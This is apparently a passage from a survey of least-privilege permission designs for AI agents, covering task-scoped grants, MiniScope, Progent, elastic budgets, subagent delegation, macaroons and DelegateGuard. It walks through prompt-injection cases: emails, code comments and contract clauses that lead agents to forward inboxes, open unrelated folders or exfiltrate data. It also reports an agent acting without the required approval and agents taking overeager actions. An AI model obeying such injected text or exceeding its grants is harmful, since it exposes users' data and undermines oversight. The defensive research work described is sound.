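The most easily overlooked weakness of separation is that users can undo much of it by sharing too many files. A Cowork user who mounts their entire home folder gives the agent much the same access it would have in a terminal. So does a Windows user who gives an agent permanent access to the six folders and then keeps approving others. People have good reason to grant broad access, because otherwise the work is interrupted whenever the agent needs a file it can't open. Separation still helps people who never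 adjust the settings, because it limits the agent's access by default.

A local boundary also doesn't control what an agent can do through accounts on other services. CodeReport Global points out that a container doesn't limit what a signed-in identity can change on GitHub or in a company's cloud. If the test fixer runs under its own Windows account but uses the developer's GitHub token, GitHub attributes its actions to the developer.

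### Should an agent have its own identity?

Anthropic leaves open whether an agent should be a principal in its own right or an extension of the user with the user's permissions. It suspects the answer will be a mixture of the two.

Much of the case for giving an agent a separate identity is practical. Existing systems can deny an account access, record what it did and shut it down, and an administrator can do all this without locking out the person the agent works for. The user's stored secrets also stay out of the agent's reach unless someone deliberately shares them. Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to give one user a second principal also supports this separation.

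People who prefer agents to act as the user can argue that the agent is doing the user's work. A developer asks a coding agent to fix a test with the tools, files and settings already on the machine, and an agent with a separate account would need to be given access to nearly all of them. It would also need an account on every outside service, and someone would have to update its permissions whenever the user's changed. If the agent's permissions fall behind the user's, it can't do the work, and if they exceed the user's, it becomes a classic confused deputy. Someone also has to record which person the agent was working for, because an account called "agent" doesn't show who is responsible for a deleted file.

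Microsoft has adopted both positions. Copilot Actions has its own account, but Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* places a coding agent that a developer directs in the developer's own session. Windows can tag the agent's processes and access tokens there to distinguish its actions from the developer's. The code that the agent runs can still go into a container that limits its access to files and the network.

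A separate identity can be used to trace an agent's actions and to restrict them, and a tag can do the first without the second. A tag in a log lets an investigator see that the agent deleted a file, but it doesn't prevent the deletion unless an access rule also checks the tag. A tag and a well-chosen container may be enough for a coding agent whose developer is watching it, because the developer can intervene and version control can restore most files. The case for a separate account is much stronger when an agent works overnight or handles requests from several people, because nobody is watching it closely and "the user" may not be one person.

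For remote services, the per-session token in Cowork is a promising compromise. It gives the agent part of the user's authority and can be cancelled separately. Services can do the same when one program acts for another, but they then have to keep track of who delegated what.

### One account per agent and several tasks

Giving each agent an account separates products from one another. Whether it separates tasks depends on when the system creates a new account.

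If the user gives both jobs in the example to Copilot Actions, the folders it may open for the tax documents are also available while it repairs the test, because the settings page has one entry for that agent. An "always allow" setting also stays in effect after the job that prompted it ends. The shared terminal had the same problem, except that the jobs ran under the user's account instead of the agent's. Subagents make it worse, because any that run in the same session use the same account.

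MXC's session isolation can do better because it can create an account for one run and remove it afterwards. A harness could give one session the code folder and another the tax folder, even if the same product did both jobs. This would roughly match the separation the user imagined when they started two agents. Two Cowork sessions with different mounted folders would give a similar result for the agents' commands.

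All this relies on the harness starting a new session for each task and on someone choosing the right folders for it. MXC also supports long-lived sessions, in which one account may serve a whole day's requests. If a harness reuses a session to save time, the next task inherits that session's permissions.

Even a new account doesn't always give an agent a clean start. Anthropic warns that agents increasingly work from material that persists between sessions, in memory features, instruction files and mounted workspaces. Text injected into any of these is loaded again in the next session. If two tasks run under separate Windows accounts but share a notes folder, the first can influence the second through that folder.

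Needs that emerge during the work are also a problem with separate accounts. If the test fixer needs a library outside the code folder, the user can share the library's folder with the agent's account, but the account keeps that permission until someone withdraws it or the session ends.

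## Setting permissions for a single task

A sandbox, a separate account or a virtual machine can keep an agent out of a folder, but someone first has to decide which folders the agent needs. The user in the two-agent example would have typed something like "fix the failing test" and "sort last year's tax documents", neither of which mentions permissions. A person or a program has to turn each request into a list of permitted files, operations and network connections, either before the agent starts or while it works. The result is a *task-scoped grant*, a permission limited to one agent, one task and the time the task takes.

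The list can go wrong in two ways. If N is the set of permissions the task turns out to need and G is the set the agent gets, then

missing permissions = N \ G

excess permissions = G \ N

where the backslash means "without". A missing permission stops the work. An excess one usually has no effect, but injected text or a mistaken model can use it. Nobody knows N for certain at the start, because an agent discovers some of the steps along the way.

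The list can also vary in detail. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes which tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, what values the call contains (such as a path or a recipient), and how much of the result the model gets back. "Sort the tax documents" could therefore become permission to use a file tool, or the narrower permission to move files within one folder.

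### Who writes the rules

Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed systems in which permissions depend on the individual user rather than on one policy that a company applies to everybody. Most come from research papers. For each system, they recorded how the user states a policy, how the system turns it into internal rules, and how it enforces those rules. Some systems use more than one method.

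| Step | Methods, with the number of systems that use them |
|---|---|
| Stating a policy | Ordinary language (6); a choice of fixed options (5); labels such as "private" and "public" (3); structured rules or program code (3); no statement by the user (5) |
| Deriving the rules | The user's policy as it stands (9); a model's prediction from the request or context (7); a model's translation of the user's policy (4); a fixed translation (2); no derivation (1) |
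| Enforcing them | A program without AI (12); code that a model writes (4); a model that judges compliance (3); the user, case by case (3); outside tools (1); no enforcement (1) |

Michael and Roesner checked systems for three qualities. Twelve systems require little effort from the user, eleven state their rules in a formal language with a precise meaning, and twelve enforce the rules deterministically, so the same call under the same rule always gets the same answer. No system has all three. An ordinary sentence is the easiest policy to write, but a program can't enforce it until something, usually a language model, translates it.

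The survey also covers five commercial agents, which the researchers tried in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. These products mostly either asked the user about each action or left the decision to a model the user had little control over. In the Claude chatbot, the researchers set creating email drafts to "Needs approval", but Claude created a draft without asking. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. The researchers found no permission settings in ChatGPT's agent mode, which works in a remote browser. Codex had a clear switch for review by a model, but it applied to every tool in the session.

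Most of the products let users change permissions later, which only six of the 21 research proposals clearly allow. Michael and Roesner could observe the products only from outside, and the products may have changed since.

Like the user, a model that reviews actions has to determine what the task authorises. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the reviewers in Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code on 372 cases each, of which 244 included an injected instruction. The reviewers made better decisions when they had an explicit statement of the authorised scope, though someone still has to write that statement.

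### What a 93% approval rate shows

In Anthropic's usage data for Claude Code, users approved 93% of permission prompts. The company says that users pay less attention to each prompt as the number grows, but the approval rate alone can't show this, since users should approve harmless requests. Measuring attention would require including requests that a careful user should refuse and counting how many users refused them. The rate does show that the great majority of prompts interrupt the user without changing what the agent does.

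Two other papers provide better evidence about attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research on permission prompts in which people paid less attention to repeated warnings and did not always understand the requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without prompts, often to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative because it showed a command but not its effect on files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

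According to Anthropic, experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching for problems. This may be sensible for a developer at the keyboard, but it doesn't work when an agent runs overnight with nobody watching.

Prompts can also request narrower permissions. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested a system called ConLeash with 16 people on nine tasks. With ordinary prompts, "Always Allow" gave the agent unrestricted use of a tool. With ConLeash, it let the agent skip later prompts only for requests within a specific boundary. The study is small, but the idea is good because people who are tired of prompts will choose "Always Allow" whatever it permits.

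Another approach is to predict whether a person would grant a permission. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) does this using the person's earlier choices and the context, to reduce the number of questions they are asked. It also found that people became much less willing to grant permissions after an agent made a mistake, so earlier choices may not predict later ones. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) similarly cites a simulation in which a rule that suited one case did not always suit a later one.

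Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a model's judgement. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) notes that the model missed 17% (about nine) of 52 selected overeager actions.

### MiniScope and the smallest sufficient set

If the operations a task involves are known, a program can compute the permissions so that nobody has to choose them. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents that use online services such as Gmail and Slack. Many services divide access into *scopes*, named bundles of operations that another program may perform on the user's account. For example, one calendar scope may cover only reading events, while another covers every calendar operation.

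MiniScope takes the list of operations in each scope from the service's public documentation. If every operation in one scope also belongs to a second, the second is broader. This gives a hierarchy without anyone having to interpret the scopes' names, which can be misleading. In Outlook, for example, `Mail.ReadWrite` doesn't include every operation in `Mail.Read`, though its name suggests it does.

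The agent then submits a plan that lists the operations it intends to perform, and MiniScope solves an optimisation problem:

minimise Σ cost(v) · x<sub>v</sub>

Here x<sub>v</sub> is 1 if the solution includes scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and cost(v) is the number of operations that scope v permits. The solution must include at least one suitable scope for every operation in the plan.

When scopes overlap, choosing the narrowest scope for each operation can grant a task more access than necessary. Suppose a task needs operations *a* and *b*. Scope 1 covers *a* and two other operations, scope 2 covers *b* and two more, and scope 3 covers *a*, *b* and two others. Choosing the narrowest scope for each operation gives scopes 1 and 2, which together permit six operations, while scope 3 alone would permit only four. Such overlaps are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations can be authorised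 through more than one branch of the scope hierarchy.

MiniScope asks the user to approve the scopes it has found, either for one use, for the session, or permanently. It holds the user's real credentials and attaches them only to calls that the approved scopes permit. If the task later needs more scopes, MiniScope keeps the existing ones and computes the smallest addition.

The researchers compared this method with asking a language model to choose the scopes, using artificial requests for ten real applications. Commercial models found the best set in 70–83% of cases and open-weight models in 20–34%. Newer models may do better than these, which date from 2025 or earlier, but there is little reason to use a model for this step when an exact calculation adds only 1–6% to the running time.

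Zhu and colleagues also examined the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six that requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 operations, but its advertised functions needed 32. The extra operations included changing and deleting email, though the connector was described to users as read-only.

In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. The evaluation did not measure how many attacks MiniScope stops. MiniScope guarantees that calls outside the approved scopes fail, but an injected instruction can still misuse anything inside them. For example, a scope for sending Slack messages typically allows messages to anyone in the workspace.

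The plan also comes from a model that may have read hostile text. In the paper's example, an email contains an instruction to delete the message after replying, and the agent adds this step to its plan. MiniScope finds the minimal permissions for whatever plan it is given, so it correctly calculates that the new plan needs full access to Gmail. The user then has to notice that answering an email shouldn't require that much access.

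"Smallest" can also be ambiguous. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope does not discuss whether its best solution is unique. Two sets of permissions may both be sufficient while each allows something the other doesn't. Counting operations is then little help in choosing between them, since one permission to delete a mailbox may be worse than twenty to read calendar entries.

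### Progent's rules for individual calls

Scopes are too coarse to let an agent message Alice but nobody else. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules that name a tool and set conditions on the values in a call. For example, a rule might let an agent read email only if it asks for the latest 20 messages. Rules can also forbid calls, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that allows it. Like ScopeGate, Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

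A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside material. It can propose changes as the agent learns more. Progent doesn't rely on the model to say whether a change is safe. It uses a *solver*, a program that can determine whether one set of logical conditions includes another. If A(P) is the set of all calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

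A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other change is an expansion and needs approval, from a person or from a setting chosen in advance.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent messages to the user's Slack account, so the agent needs permission to read email and use Slack, which is an expansion. Once the agent learns the account's name, Progent limits the Slack permission to that recipient without needing approval. One of the emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the model that writes the rules follows this instruction and adds permission to send email, the solver identifies the change as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

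*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warned that hostile tool results could cause Progent's updates to loosen its policy. The solver's check addresses this risk, provided that the approver sometimes rejects an update.

The main security tests used AgentDojo, with GPT-4o both running the agent and writing the rules.

| Configuration | Successful attacks |
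|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

With Progent, the agent completed about as many tasks as it did without a defense. It completed somewhat fewer when the first policy stayed fixed than when the policy could be expanded. On a second set of tests, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most of the attacks that still worked used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

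The 1.0% result is impressive, but the solver's objections have no effect under automatic approval, so the figure measures how well GPT-4o wrote the rules. The drop from 39.9% to 2.5% comes entirely from rules GPT-4o wrote before seeing any hostile text. Writing rules in advance works well when the request makes the goal clear, as many AgentDojo requests do.

Only 6% of updates expanded access. If this held in ordinary use, people would see few prompts, each for a real increase in access. Michael and Roesner reviewed a version of Progent from August 2025 and did not count it among the systems that spare the user effort. The later version arguably comes close to meeting all three of their aims, because a model drafts the formal rules and a fixed program enforces them.

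### Predicting permissions from the request

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, by the independent researcher Halil Burak Noyan, tests whether a small model can predict which permissions a task needs from its description alone. An agent gets a permission only if the employee's department may use it, a *classifier* (a model that sorts text into categories) predicts that the task needs it, and it does not form a prohibited combination with another permission.

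Noyan used 600 artificial tasks from six departments of an invented company, with 15 possible permissions, and kept 100 of the tasks for testing. The baseline agent had all 15 permissions. Each permission scores one to three points according to its risk, so the baseline's total is 31 points.

| Limits on the agent | Risk points removed | Tasks that lost a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
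| Department limits | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 84.2% | 21% |
| Department limits and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| All three checks | 84.4% | 23% |

The gap between 27.9% and 84.4% shows how much access a job role includes that a single task doesn't use. But the score also rises when the system removes permissions the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The last column is therefore just as important, and it shows that more than one task in five would have failed or required someone to step in.

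Before the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for practical use. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lose a needed permission, and precision, roughly the share of granted permissions that were needed, had to reach 0.90. No configuration met both. In its standard configuration, Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general model, withheld a needed permission from only 11% of tasks, but it granted more unneeded permissions.

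Prohibiting combinations of capabilities, such as reading a database and sending web requests, added no benefit after the classifier had run. When Noyan tested the prohibitions without the classifier, as a fallback, they removed 11.5–13.6% of the risk points in three departments but blocked 6–31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks would have used only one capability from a prohibited pair. It would be better to block an agent only when it tries to use the second, which Noyan recommends but has not tested.

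All the tasks were legitimate, so the 84.4% measures a reduction in what an attacker could use, not in successful attacks. An attacker who can influence the task description may be able to get the classifier to grant more permissions. Noyan thinks finer permissions would help more than a better classifier, because a single permission to read a database covers both harmless and highly sensitive records.

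### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues assume that the first grant of permissions will often be wrong. In their proposal, *elastic least privilege*, an agent has a small *baseline* of permissions and can temporarily acquire others within an *envelope* its owner set in advance. A *ceiling* forbids certain combinations altogether. In their main example, the agent can't combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change things outside. The system records what the agent has had access to during the session, so giving up access to private data doesn't make it safe to publish something afterwards.

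Extra permissions draw on a budget that refills over time. Reading costs one unit a minute, writing three and administration nine. The price rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, by the factor

s = 1 / (1 − φ)

where φ is the largest share of any forbidden combination that the session already contains. With one of three forbidden properties, prices go up by half. With two, they triple, and the system refuses the third at any price. Repeated requests also become more expensive. An agent can hold an extra read permission for at most 60 minutes and a write permission for 20, and it loses all its extra permissions if the budget runs out. The model sees the prices, so it can choose a cheaper route.

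The paper illustrates this with a coding agent that repairs a failed build. The agent reads the code for six minutes, gets write access for another six, and then gives up both permissions, using 93 units in total. Taking both for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240. In a second task, the agent is summarising bug reports when injected text leads it to collect private code. It gets read access to eight private repositories before the next requires too many units. The ceiling stops it from publishing anything, and the owner receives one combined request for 22 more repositories, which would be hard to mistake for part of the task.

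These numbers come from a short simulation whose parameters the researchers chose to make the behaviour visible. The proposal has no measured baseline, attack success rate or figure for lost tasks. One weakness in the example is that the agent reads eight private repositories before the budget stops it. The strict ceiling can also block legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public project, unless the owner makes an exception.

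Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, tested one part of the idea in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They gave eight models a choice of six tools in each of 544 scenarios. Three tools had more power than the job required, and the first call to each of the other three failed with a temporary error. Labels showing each tool's privilege reduced premature use of the powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. Labels showing response times had no such effect.

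On most models, however, the privilege labels mainly delayed the use of a powerful tool until the ordinary tools had failed once. Adding an instruction to prefer low privilege worked better. In the best case, the share of scenarios completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. Nearly half the scenarios still did not end safely, and nothing enforced the labels, so the paper recommends the labels as an easy addition to enforced limits.

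### The two agents' permissions written out

The terminal in the two-agent example can access the whole disk. In the table, "move" includes renaming. The table omits the right to run installed programs because both agents need it.

| Resource | Terminal has | Test fixer needs | Tax sorter needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code folder | Read, edit, move, delete | Read, edit | Nothing |
| Tax folder | Read, edit, move, delete | Nothing | Read, move |
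| Shared library folder | Read, edit, move, delete | Nothing | Nothing |
| The user's other files | Read, edit, move, delete | Nothing | Nothing |
| Network | Connect | Nothing | Nothing |

The terminal's grant H has 17 entries, four for each of the four groups of files and one for the network. The agents' needs are much smaller:

N<sub>test</sub> = {read code, edit code}

N<sub>tax</sub> = {read tax, move tax}

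Each agent gets all of H, so each has 15 permissions it doesn't need. That number depends on how finely one divides the disk, so it doesn't measure risk. What the extra permissions allow matters more. For the test fixer, H \ N<sub>test</sub> includes reading and deleting the tax documents.

If the user reduces the terminal's grant to the four permissions in N<sub>test</sub> ∪ N<sub>tax</sub>, each agent still has two excess permissions, the ones for the other agent's folder. Removing those requires a separate grant for each agent.

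### When the task needs one more folder

With its own grant of two permissions, the test fixer starts work and traces the fault to a function in the shared library. It now needs to read a folder that nobody had thought of:

N<sub>test</sub> \ G = {read library}

The published designs would handle the request differently.

| Arrangement | Result of the request to read the library |
|---|---|
| Terminal with access to the whole disk | The read succeeds, as a read of the tax folder would |
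| Grant fixed at the start | The read fails, and the agent has to stop or find another way |
| Progent's rules | The solver identifies an expansion, and the approver decides |
| Elastic least privilege | The agent gets temporary read access if the library is in the envelope and the budget allows it |

MiniScope would find the smallest permission to add and ask the user to approve it, though someone would first have to build a hierarchy of permissions for folders. If the user approves only the library, the grant has three entries and includes nothing the task doesn't need. If the user is in a hurry and approves the whole home folder, the tax documents are exposed again. Read access to the library may not be enough, because the repair may require editing it.

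Suppose a stranger has left a comment in the code claiming that the test's sample data is in the tax folder, and the agent asks to read that folder. Like the request for the library, this one is for read-only access to a single folder. The solver correctly classifies both requests as expansions, but it can't determine that only the library request serves the task.

### Who may widen a grant

An agent needs enough permissions to finish its task, but granting too many restores the mismatch that per-task permissions are meant to remove. One solution is to start with few permissions and add more as needed, which the Model Context Protocol also recommends for access to its servers. The agent usually discovers that it needs more by reading something that may be hostile, so it should not be able to approve its own requests.

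One approach is to set the outer limit on an agent's permissions before the agent reads anything. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a coding harness in which a model predicts the task's permissions before it has access to repository text or tool output. The harness checks the prediction and turns it into a limit for the whole task. Repository text therefore can't influence the limit, but the prediction also can't account for a fault in an unexpected library.

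*Beyond OAuth* (2026) derives permissions from the wording of the request and shows the user a permission dialog when a call goes beyond it. This depends on the request being specific. "Pay £40 to the plumber" identifies an amount and a recipient, but "pay the attached bill" leaves both to a document that someone else wrote. The paper suggests that the agent resolve such references before submitting the task for authorisation. This avoids a later permission dialog, but the document may then affect the permissions, so someone should check the completed request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* raises the related concern that a manipulated prompt may lead to a request for broader permissions than the user intended.

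The user can also decide earlier. Permissions that cover the project's libraries but not the tax folder would let the test fixer continue without a prompt, and would block the stranger's request just as quickly. Users won't foresee every library, but they can probably say which folders have nothing to do with programming. *AC4A* (2026) makes such permissions easier to write. A user can ask in ordinary language for access to July's calendar entries, and the system drafts a formal permission for the user to review or change.

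Some requests will still fall outside what the user has approved, and a person will have to decide on them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that people care whether an action matches what they wanted and whether they can undo it. They can't learn either from a prompt that shows only a command. Parkinson and colleagues add that the prompt should explain the request using facts the permission system itself holds, such as the original task and the resource requested, because injected text may control the agent's own account of why it needs access. If the prompt shows that an agent assigned to fix a test has asked to open the tax folder, the user has a fair chance of noticing that something is wrong.

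## Passing part of a grant to a subagent and taking it back

Suppose the user lets the test fixer read the shared library, so its grant now contains three permissions: read code, edit code and read library. The test fixer then starts a subagent to find the faulty function. The subagent only needs to read the library, but in several widely used products it would get all three permissions by default. The subagent may also start programs of its own, and some of them may still be running when the test passes. A grant made for one task can therefore spread to other agents and programs, and remain in use after the task is done.

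### What subagents inherit

According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, Codex subagents inherit the session's current sandbox policy. Codex also reapplies any permission changes the user made during the session, even if the subagent's own configuration file sets different defaults. If a user turned the sandbox off earlier in the session to run one command, it would apparently also be off for a subagent configured as read-only. By default, Codex doesn't let subagents start further subagents.

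According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a Claude Code subagent inherits the main conversation's permission mode and most of its tools unless the subagent's definition changes them. The definition can remove tools, but it can also add access. For example, it can connect the subagent to an MCP server that the main conversation can't use, or let the subagent edit files without asking even if the main conversation asks before each edit. A subagent can skip all permission prompts only if the main conversation does.

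In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) measured how much authority subagents have in three coding agents. They listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace, and determined from each product's rules who could bring each one about. A participant scores 1 for an outcome it can achieve alone and 1/2 if it needs one other participant, such as a user who approves the request. In Codex, subagents scored the same as the main agent: 0.764 when the user approves requests and 1.000 with full access. In Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, the general subagent matched the main agent's 0.527 in the default mode, but the investigator subagent scored only 0.115. In OpenCode, an open-source agent, the planning agent can't use the ordinary file-editing tool but can delegate to a subagent that can.

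Calling a tool can also pass on authority, as when the finance subagent made a payment during a read-only task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* adds that a subagent's credential may identify the agent's software but not the user, so the tool can't determine whose authority the call depends on.

### A subset at every step

The repair is to apply attenuation, familiar from capability systems, each time one agent delegates to another. If K<sub>i</sub> is the set of permissions at one link of the chain, the next link must satisfy

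K<sub>i+1</sub> ⊆ K<sub>i</sub>

Tallam defines the authority of the last agent in the chain as the permissions that every link contains:

K* = K<sub>0</sub> ∩ K<sub>1</sub> ∩ … ∩ K<sub>n</sub>

Time limits follow the same rule, so a permission can't last longer for the subagent than for the agent that passed it on. Suppose the test fixer starts a searcher to find the faulty function, and the searcher finds some library files and starts a summariser to describe them.

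| Link | Permissions passed on | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| User to test fixer | Read code, edit code, read library | 60 minutes |
| Test fixer to searcher | Read code, read library | 20 minutes |
| Searcher to summariser | Read library | 5 minutes |

The intersection is {read library}. If a library file contains an injected instruction to change the code, the summariser can't carry it out, although the test fixer two links above it could.

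Now suppose a faulty configuration file also gives the summariser permission to read the tax folder. A system that checks each delegation rejects this one, because the searcher never had that permission. A system that computes the intersection when the summariser opens a file gets {read library} again. If every delegation obeys the subset rule, the intersection is the last set, so the later check matters only when the earlier one has failed.

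*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves by induction that no chain of delegations can exceed the original grant, because each step can only remove permissions or add conditions. The proof assumes that something outside the agents verifies every step. The paper also cites a technical report on cA2A, a system that checked 5,400 generated chains at about 0.22 milliseconds per link.

Comparing two grants is harder than the formula makes it look. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) points out that the comparison depends on what the permissions mean, and a computer can't tell from the words alone that "read customer case 123" is narrower than "read all support records". *Overlaying Governance* (2026) likewise finds that each field has to define its own ordering of permissions. Folders are fairly easy to compare because one folder contains another. Spending limits need an extra rule.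 If the test fixer may make 100 paid requests and starts three subagents with 100 each, every subagent passes the subset check, but together they can make 300. AOS therefore requires that the subagents' budgets add up to no more than their parent has left.

The rule also allows a parent to pass on all its permissions, because a set is a subset of itself. Codex's default inheritance satisfies the rule without narrowing anything. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) gives the example of a research assistant that calls a web search skill and a file-writing skill. The subset rule prevents either skill from getting permissions the assistant lacks, but somebody still has to decide that the search skill doesn't need to write files.

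Claude Code's extra MCP servers break the rule if the main conversation is seen as the source of the subagent's authority. But the user can also be seen as granting the server directly by writing the subagent's definition. AOS recommends this second route, a new grant from an independent authority, when a subagent needs more than its parent has. The distinction matters if the definition came with a stranger's project. Claude Code loads a server defined in a project's subagent file only after the user has trusted that folder.

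### OAuth, token exchange and macaroons

When an agent uses an online service, its permissions are usually contained in a token. The scopes that MiniScope minimises are part of OAuth, a standard that lets a program use someone's account without their password. The program requests scopes, the user agrees, and an authorisation server issues an access token. The program attaches the token to its requests, and the service checks it. If the test fixer passes its token unchanged to a subagent, the subagent gets every scope in it.

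*Token exchange* is an OAuth extension for delegation. The test fixer gives the authorisation server its token and asks for a new one for the subagent, ideally with fewer scopes. Tallam objects that the standard doesn't enforce the reduction, so a program can receive scopes that an intermediary in the chain never had. Tallam also argues that the new token doesn't preserve the chain of delegation, whereas *Delegation Without Trust* says that it does. Neither considers the standard a guarantee that rights will narrow at each step.

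*Macaroons*, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, let any holder narrow a token without contacting the server. The service has a secret key k. It issues a token with an identifier and a signature:

s<sub>0</sub> = HMAC(k, identifier)

HMAC is a function that combines a key and a text into a short code, which nobody can compute without the key. To add a restriction c<sub>1</sub>, such as "read only", the test fixer uses the existing signature as the key for a new one:

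s<sub>1</sub> = HMAC(s<sub>0</sub>, c<sub>1</sub>)

It then gives the subagent the identifier, the restriction and s<sub>1</sub>, but keeps s<sub>0</sub>. The subagent can add "only the library" in the same way before passing the token on. When a request arrives, the service repeats the calculation from its secret key and checks every restriction. A subagent that deleted "read only" would need s<sub>0</sub> to produce a valid signature, and it can't calculate s<sub>0</sub> from s<sub>1</sub>.

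A macaroon can leak, like an API key, and a thief can use it within its restrictions unless one of those restrictions ties it to a particular holder. The service also has to understand every restriction a holder might add.

### What a local check can't learn from a token

The kernel doesn't check any of these tokens when a program opens a file. A macaroon restricted to the library is only data in the program's memory, so the program can open the tax folder without presenting it.

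A subagent is often just another conversation managed by the same harness, so its file requests may reach the kernel from the same process as the test fixer's. Even when the processes differ, a local check can't determine who delegated the work, for what purpose, or whether someone has since cancelled it.

A harness can enforce the token's limits by turning them into a separate sandbox policy for each subagent. Alternatively, it can send every file request through a program that checks tokens, but this works only if the subagent has no other way to open files.

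### What frameworks and standards leave out

*Delegation Without Trust* examined what developers get when they build a multi-agent system from existing parts. Dantuluri and Sundi, who wrote it, work for VotalAI, which sells software for controlling agents, so they have a commercial interest in finding gaps. But their test is a good one, because it requires that an agent be unable to exceed the authority it was given even if an attacker fully controls the model's output.

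The researchers considered four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that acquires extra permissions, and a compromised subagent with too much access. They ran a scripted agent in the framework LangGraph, inspected the code of two others, CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the Model Context Protocol's authorisation specification. By default, the three frameworks prevented none of the threats. The protocol does somewhat better because its tokens are short-lived and each works with only one server, but it has no rule for narrowing authority when one agent passes it to another.

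These frameworks aren't presented as authorisation systems, and developers can add their own checks. The result for LangGraph matches Mellafe Zuvic's audit, which found no default check on individual calls. Dantuluri and Sundi also rated nine standards against eight requirements. Part of that comparison follows. It includes SPIFFE, a standard that gives each running program a cryptographic identity.

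| Standard | Traces authority to a person | Narrows rights at each step | Ties a token to its holder | Supports revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.1 | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Token exchange | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| SPIFFE | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| Macaroons | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |

No standard meets all eight requirements, and no common profile combines them for delegation between agents. The ratings reflect the researchers' reading of the specifications. Two of their tables disagree about whether the Model Context Protocol supports revocation, but the broader finding doesn't depend on such details.

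They wrote a broker of about 160 lines of code to show that the pieces can work together. Each time an agent delegates a task, the broker issues a narrower, short-lived token tied to the receiving agent, and it checks every tool call itself. It blocked all four threats, resisted 11 attacks on its own design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds.

In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised subagent could perform 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared one token. The ratio means little because 8,100 is just the total number of actions in the simulated environment. The useful result is that the number of actions a subagent could perform depended on its task and didn't grow with the environment. The broker doesn't stop an attacker who can impersonate the subagent from using its token. The researchers have not yet tested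 the broker inside a real framework or with a live model.

### DelegateGuard

*DelegateGuard* applies the subset rule to the movement of data. A trusted program called an adapter turns the user's task into a first grant. The grant specifies its holder, its purpose, the kinds of data the holder may carry, the permitted operations, and where the data may go. It also records how many further levels of delegation are allowed and whether someone has revoked it.

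In the paper's main example, an agent summarises a confidential contract and asks a subagent to format the summary.

| Part of the grant | Main agent | Formatting subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Summarise the contract | Format the summary |
| Operations | Read, transform, send, delegate | Transform, send |
| Destinations | The user's reply, internal systems | The user's reply |

When the main agent delegates, DelegateGuard checks that the new grant's purpose falls within the original purpose, that its data types, operations and destinations are subsets of the main agent's, and that it allows fewer further levels of delegation. It then checks each action the subagent proposes against the new grant and confirms that nobody has revoked that grant or any grant above it. If an injected clause in the contract leads the subagent to try to send the text to an outside address, DelegateGuard refuses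 because that destination isn't in the grant.

The benchmark combines five office workflows with three places where injected text can appear and three kinds of violation, which gives 45 attacks. DelegateGuard blocked all 45 and allowed all 45 matching legitimate actions. Each attack involved an action outside the grant, so these results show only that DelegateGuard follows its rules. Two small open-weight models proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of the 45 cases, and DelegateGuard blocked all of those actions.

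The comparison with other defences is more informative. The team ran complete workflows with one or more subagents, 450 runs in all.

| Defence | Attacked runs that leaked data | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 100% |
| Fixed list of allowed destinations | 20% | 100% |
| Rules about where each type of data may go | 20% | 100% |
| Filter that blocks secret text | 0% | 20% |
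| DelegateGuard | 20% | 100% |

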